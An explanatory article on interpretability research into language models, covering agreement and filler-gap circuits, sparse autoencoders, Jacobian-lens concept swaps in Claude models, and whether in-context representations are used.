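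Researchers have since found similar circuits in larger models. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) cites a 2025 study that found agreement circuits with fewer than 250 components in Gemma-2-2B as well as Pythia-70M. The paper also follows Pythia-1B through training. Over time, fewer neurons control agreement, and a different attention head comes to carry most of the information about grammatical number to the verb. By the end of training, a sparse circuit accounts for most of the model's agreement behaviour.

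### Questions, clefts and missing objects

In "I know who the man liked", *who* is the object of *liked*, although it comes at the front of the clause. Linguists call *who* the filler and the empty place after *liked* the gap. "I know that the man liked" has no filler, so the verb still needs an object, such as *him*. A model that tracks fillers should predict that the first sentence will end after *liked* and the second will continue.

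Other constructions have the same property. "It was the boy that the man liked" is complete, but "It was clear that the man liked" is not. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) tests whether Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters handle seven such constructions in the same way.

They used activation patching on a single direction, copying its value from a sentence with a gap into a matching sentence without one. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained the direction so that this edit would switch the model's prediction, for example from *him* to a full stop. They also tested the edit on a construction left out of training. This test was more informative because the training rewarded success on the other constructions.

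The study used two controls. One was subject–verb agreement over a similar distance. The other compared verbs that take an object with verbs that don't, such as *liked* and *ran*, where the choice is again between *him* and a full stop, so an edit that only made full stops more likely would have worked there too. In sentences with one clause, the edit had a significantly larger effect on other filler-gap constructions than on either control, at every position tested. This is good evidence that the models use a partly shared representation of the missing object across these constructions.

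The sharing was uneven. Edits worked better when both sentences were about people or both were about things, even within one construction, although the distinction doesn't affect the grammar. Edits trained on other constructions tended to help rare constructions more than common ones. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that models learn separate mechanisms for common constructions and reuse them for similar rare ones. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only seven constructions, two of which don't fit the pattern well. *Filling in the Mechanisms* (2026), a later study of how models learn these dependencies, also describes the representation as shared despite the constructions' unequal contributions.

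The edits also transferred poorly to longer sentences such as "I know who the woman said that the man liked". An edit trained on single clauses worked up to *woman*, where the two kinds of sentence still look alike. It lost much of its effect at *said* but recovered to clearly above chance at *liked*. If the model applied one abstract rule to every clause, the effect should have been steadier.

All the test sentences were in English and followed fixed templates, so the distance between the filler and the gap varied little within each template. The experiment shows that models carry information about the filler forward to the verb, but the limited variation in distance makes it weaker evidence about hierarchy than the sentences about the athlete and the managers.

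Millière and Buckner conclude from such work that models can become sensitive to hierarchical structure through statistical learning, contrary to Chomsky's early arguments. They add that this doesn't show how children learn grammar, since children hear far fewer words than a large model is trained on.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so editing it may change more than one concept. Because of superposition, a model may represent a concept as a direction spread over many neurons. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to find such directions without specifying the concepts in advance.

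1. The autoencoder multiplies an activation by a matrix of learned weights and adds an offset, which gives one number for each feature in its dictionary.
2. It sets the negative numbers to zero. After training, most features have a value of zero for any given activation.
3. It multiplies each remaining value by that feature's direction, a vector of length 1, and adds up the results to reconstruct the activation.
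4. Training adjusts the weights to make the reconstruction accurate while keeping the feature values small and mostly zero.

If fᵢ is the value of feature i and vᵢ its direction, the activation x is

x = Σ fᵢvᵢ + b + error

where b is a learned constant vector. Training minimizes

‖error‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

λ determines how strongly training favours using few features. Marks and colleagues used dictionaries with 64 times as many features as the activation has dimensions, or 32,768 features for Pythia-70M.

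To edit a feature, researchers change its value, add the corresponding amount of its direction to the activation, and run the later layers on the result. To interpret a feature, they look at the texts that activate it and the words it makes more likely.

Marks and colleagues also used this method on a classifier trained to tell professors from nurses, using data in which gender perfectly predicted profession. On balanced test data, the classifier's answers matched people's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9%. After a person removed the features that seemed irrelevant to the task, the figures were 54.0% for gender and 88.5% for profession. The feature labels were therefore accurate enough to be useful. But the removed features might respond to words such as *she* and *his*, so the experiment doesn't show that the model has a general concept of gender.

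### Why the features depend on the dictionary

A made-up example shows why a feature may not correspond to a fixed concept in the model. Suppose a dictionary has the directions (1, 0) for *young*, (0, 1) for *dog* and (0.8, 0.6) for *puppy*. The activation (1.6, 1.2) equals 1.6 of *young* plus 1.2 of *dog*, but it also equals 2 of *puppy*. Both reconstructions are perfect, but training favours *puppy* because its feature value is 2, while the values for *young* and *dog* add up to 2.8.

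If the dictionary had room for only two features, the activation for a puppy might appear as *young* and *dog*. A larger dictionary might have a separate *puppy* feature, so enlarging the dictionary can split a concept even though the model hasn't changed. This can also mislead someone editing the model, because disabling the *dog* feature in the larger dictionary would have no effect on puppies.

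The autoencoders of Marks and colleagues also failed to reconstruct 1–15% of the variation in the activations, and removing these errors from the residual stream severely damaged the model's performance. Their circuits include the errors as components. Because one error component can contain a great deal of information, they acknowledge that the comparison between 100 components and 1,500 neurons isn't entirely fair.

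*RelP* (2025) used the same autoencoders but estimated each component's effect differently, and again found that the feature circuits captured agreement efficiently. However, *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* cites a 2026 result that circuits built directly from activations in the feed-forward networks can be just as sparse. If that holds generally, researchers may not need an autoencoder to find a small circuit. The choice of comparison may explain part of the disagreement, because Marks and colleagues included individual numbers from the residual stream among their "neurons", and there is little reason to expect those numbers to be meaningful.

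Feature labels can also be incomplete. In the study by Marks and colleagues, people rated features as much easier to interpret than neurons, but a feature that is easy to label can still respond to other things that nobody checked. Large dictionaries have too many features for people to label, so researchers often use another language model, which can also miss some of what a feature responds to.

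Sometimes the labels come from a probe, as in Diera and Scherp's work on relations between words, so the autoencoder didn't identify those relations by itself. Their edits were also weak or unstable in the two smaller models.

### Swapping one concept for another

Ideally, a feature for a concept works in more than one language. *J-Space* (2026), an article on Hugging Face, notes that Anthropic had already traced multilingual circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026), a later Anthropic study, describes an edit to such a representation in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had to give the opposite of the Chinese word for "small". In the middle layers, the researchers found representations associated with the English words *big* and *bigger*. When they replaced these with those for *long* and *longer*, the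 model answered with the Chinese word for "long".

This study found the directions with a method called the Jacobian lens instead of an autoencoder. The method gives each token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer. Moving an activation along the direction for *spider* makes the model more likely, on average, to write *spider* at that position or later.

To find these directions, the researchers calculated how small changes to an activation affect the activations in the last layer. They averaged the results over many positions in 1,000 texts to get a matrix J for each layer. Apart from a rescaling step, the scores for an activation h are

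softmax(UJh)

where U is the matrix the model normally uses to turn its last activation into predictions. Each row of UJ is the direction for one token. The averaging is meant to separate a general readiness to say a word from its effect in one particular text.

The researchers could then swap two concepts by exchanging the amounts of their directions in an activation. For example, if an activation contained 3 times the *spider* direction and 0.5 times the *ant* direction, the edited version would contain 0.5 times the *spider* direction and 3 times the *ant* direction. The part of the activation at right angles to both directions would stay the same.

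A better test of the method changes a concept that the model needs but doesn't write. The method finds directions by their effect on words, so adding *ant* would be expected to make the model write *ant*. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model answered 8. After the swap from *spider* to *ant*, it answered 6. On 50 such questions, swapping the concept made the expected new answer the model's top choice 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

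The direction for *spider* might overlap with the one for 8, in which case the edit would change the answer directly. To test this, the researchers also swapped the answers. Swapping the animals typically took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the number of legs.

They also built a direction for each unspoken concept without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that implied the concept in different ways. They split each direction into the part that a few lens directions could reproduce, which they call the J-space component, and the rest. The J-space component accounted for only about 10–15% of the direction's variation. The table shows how often each edit produced the expected answer on 90 questions.

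| What the researchers swapped | Expected answer |
|---|---|
| Lens directions for the two concepts | 60% |
| J-space components only | 61% |
| Everything except the J-space components | 28% |
| Everything except the J-space components, with the J-space components held at their original values | 6% |

The last row suggests that the rest of the direction also works mostly by changing the J-space component in later layers. Comparing the two parts is a stronger control than comparing with random edits, because the ineffective part also carries information about the concept. A probe could plausibly read the concept from either part, but the model relies mainly on the smaller one to answer.

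### Used for one task but not another

The same study gave the model short passages in Spanish and other languages, then replaced its representation of the passage's language with that of another language, such as Spanish with French. After this change, the model called the Spanish passage French. When prompted to name an author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence that the researchers inserted.

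The word *Spanish* appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so a probe would have found the information each time. But whether the model used that representation depended on the task. The model must have had other information about the language to keep writing in Spanish. That information may have come from the passage, since the researchers edited only the tokens of the question.

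A second experiment avoided this problem by editing every position. The model either continued a text with lines of the right length or reported how many characters were in a line. Changing number representations from the forties to the sixties changed a reported count from 46 to 65 but didn't affect where the model broke lines. No number words appeared in the lens during the line-breaking task.

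Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information in the brain available for speech and reasoning. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who helped develop the global workspace theory, report in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that their questions were part of the reason Gurnee and colleagues revised the paper. Anthropic invited their comments, according to its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Anthropic still ran the main experiments itself, on its own models.

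The lens covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers. A swap may fail because the model doesn't use the concept or because the lens has the wrong direction for it.

### Meanings defined in the prompt

These experiments used concepts that the models had learned during training. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can use new meanings that they learn from a prompt.

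The researchers arranged common, unrelated words on a hidden grid or line. For grids, they showed the model a long sequence of words that followed a wandering path, each word next to the previous one. For lines, they showed it pairs of neighbouring words. Core Francisco Park and colleagues had earlier found that the activations for the words gradually come to reflect such a layout.

Lepori and colleagues confirmed this in three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2. One of their measures was

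Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over neighbouring words / Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over all pairs of words

where hᵢ is the average activation for word i. The value falls as neighbouring words move closer together compared with other pairs. They also checked whether distances between activations matched distances on the grid.

In the first experiment, the model had to name a word that could come next in a sequence. It did this reliably when it was continuing the sequence in its own answer, but struggled when the sequence was in the user's message, separated from the answer by a few formatting tokens. The activations reflected the layout about equally well in both cases, so a worse internal map doesn't explain the difference.

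The second experiment required the model to apply a rule to the layout. After the sequence, the prompt included up to ten examples that paired each word with, for example, the word two rows below it. The model then had to apply the same rule to a new word. On four-by-four grids, the open models reached about 40% accuracy with rules of one or two steps. For one-step rules, this is barely better than the 33% from randomly choosing a word that had appeared next to the given one. The two-step result is more encouraging because that shortcut doesn't work for two-step rules. Performance on most other tasks was poor.

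To find out why, the researchers put each word's coordinates in the prompt. Accuracy rose substantially, to over 75% for some models on the small grid, so the models could often learn the rule when given the layout explicitly. The words' activations also reflected the layout less well in the examples than in the original sequence. Longer sequences and worked examples of the whole task didn't solve the problem.

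Lepori and colleagues call representations like these inert, meaning that they play no causal role in the model's response to a given task. Their evidence is indirect, because they didn't edit the activations. Attention may also explain why the layout appears in the activations without being much use. Each word in the sequence follows one of its neighbours on the grid, so attention that mixes in recent words would make neighbours' activations more similar, even if the model never represented rows and columns.

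They also tested four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5. Most of these could name a valid next word. Some did fairly well at applying rules to lines, but accuracy fell sharply on grids. With explicit coordinates, the two Gemini models were nearly perfect, so the rule wasn't the problem.

When asked to describe the hidden layout, the Gemini models usually mentioned a grid of the right size. An answer counted as correct even if it put the words in the wrong places. Stating the grid's size in the prompt improved accuracy on the rules but didn't make it perfect.

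Limiting written reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Pro worse, while removing it sometimes made Flash much better. The researchers couldn't examine these models' activations, so they don't know whether the models lacked a good map or failed to use one. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

These results limit the claim that models have reusable concepts. A model can apply a concept like *spider* to a question because it had many chances to learn how during training. It may not be able to apply a relation it has just picked up, even when that relation can be detected in its activations.

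### What an edit proves

If editing a representation along a direction changes the model's output as intended, and random or closely matched edits do not, this shows that later layers respond to that direction. If a probe can also decode the information from the representation, the information is both present and used.

An edit doesn't show that the direction matches its label exactly. If a direction stands for China, swapping it in for France should change every answer that depends on the country. Gurnee and colleagues tested this kind of swap with countries, months, animals and number words, using four questions for each category, such as those about a country's capital, language and continent. The swaps gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The directions are therefore reusable, but they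 don't capture all the information needed to answer questions about each item.

A label can also fit the cases researchers tested but fail on others. Millière and Buckner describe probes that seemed to detect whether a model represented a statement as true. The probes did worse than chance when Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tried them on negated versions of the same statements. Editing a model's representations along the direction such a probe finds might change the model's answers, but it would be a mistake to call that direction the model's concept of truth.

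Context shifts each word's activation differently, so adding one fixed vector for a concept leaves out meaningful differences, as Hu and colleagues point out. An edit can also create an activation that no ordinary text would produce. The model's response then shows what it can do with that activation, which may differ from what it normally does.

If changing *spider* to *ant* inside the model makes it answer 6, the model connects the two states with different numbers of legs. Such an edit doesn't show that a state refers to anything outside the model. The model could have learned the connection entirely from text, and the result would be the same whether or not the state referred to real spiders.

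Similarly, suppose a model said that spiders have six legs, and switching its internal state from *ant* to *spider* corrected the answer. This wouldn't show that the original state misrepresented a spider. That state might only have caused the model to produce a wrong word.
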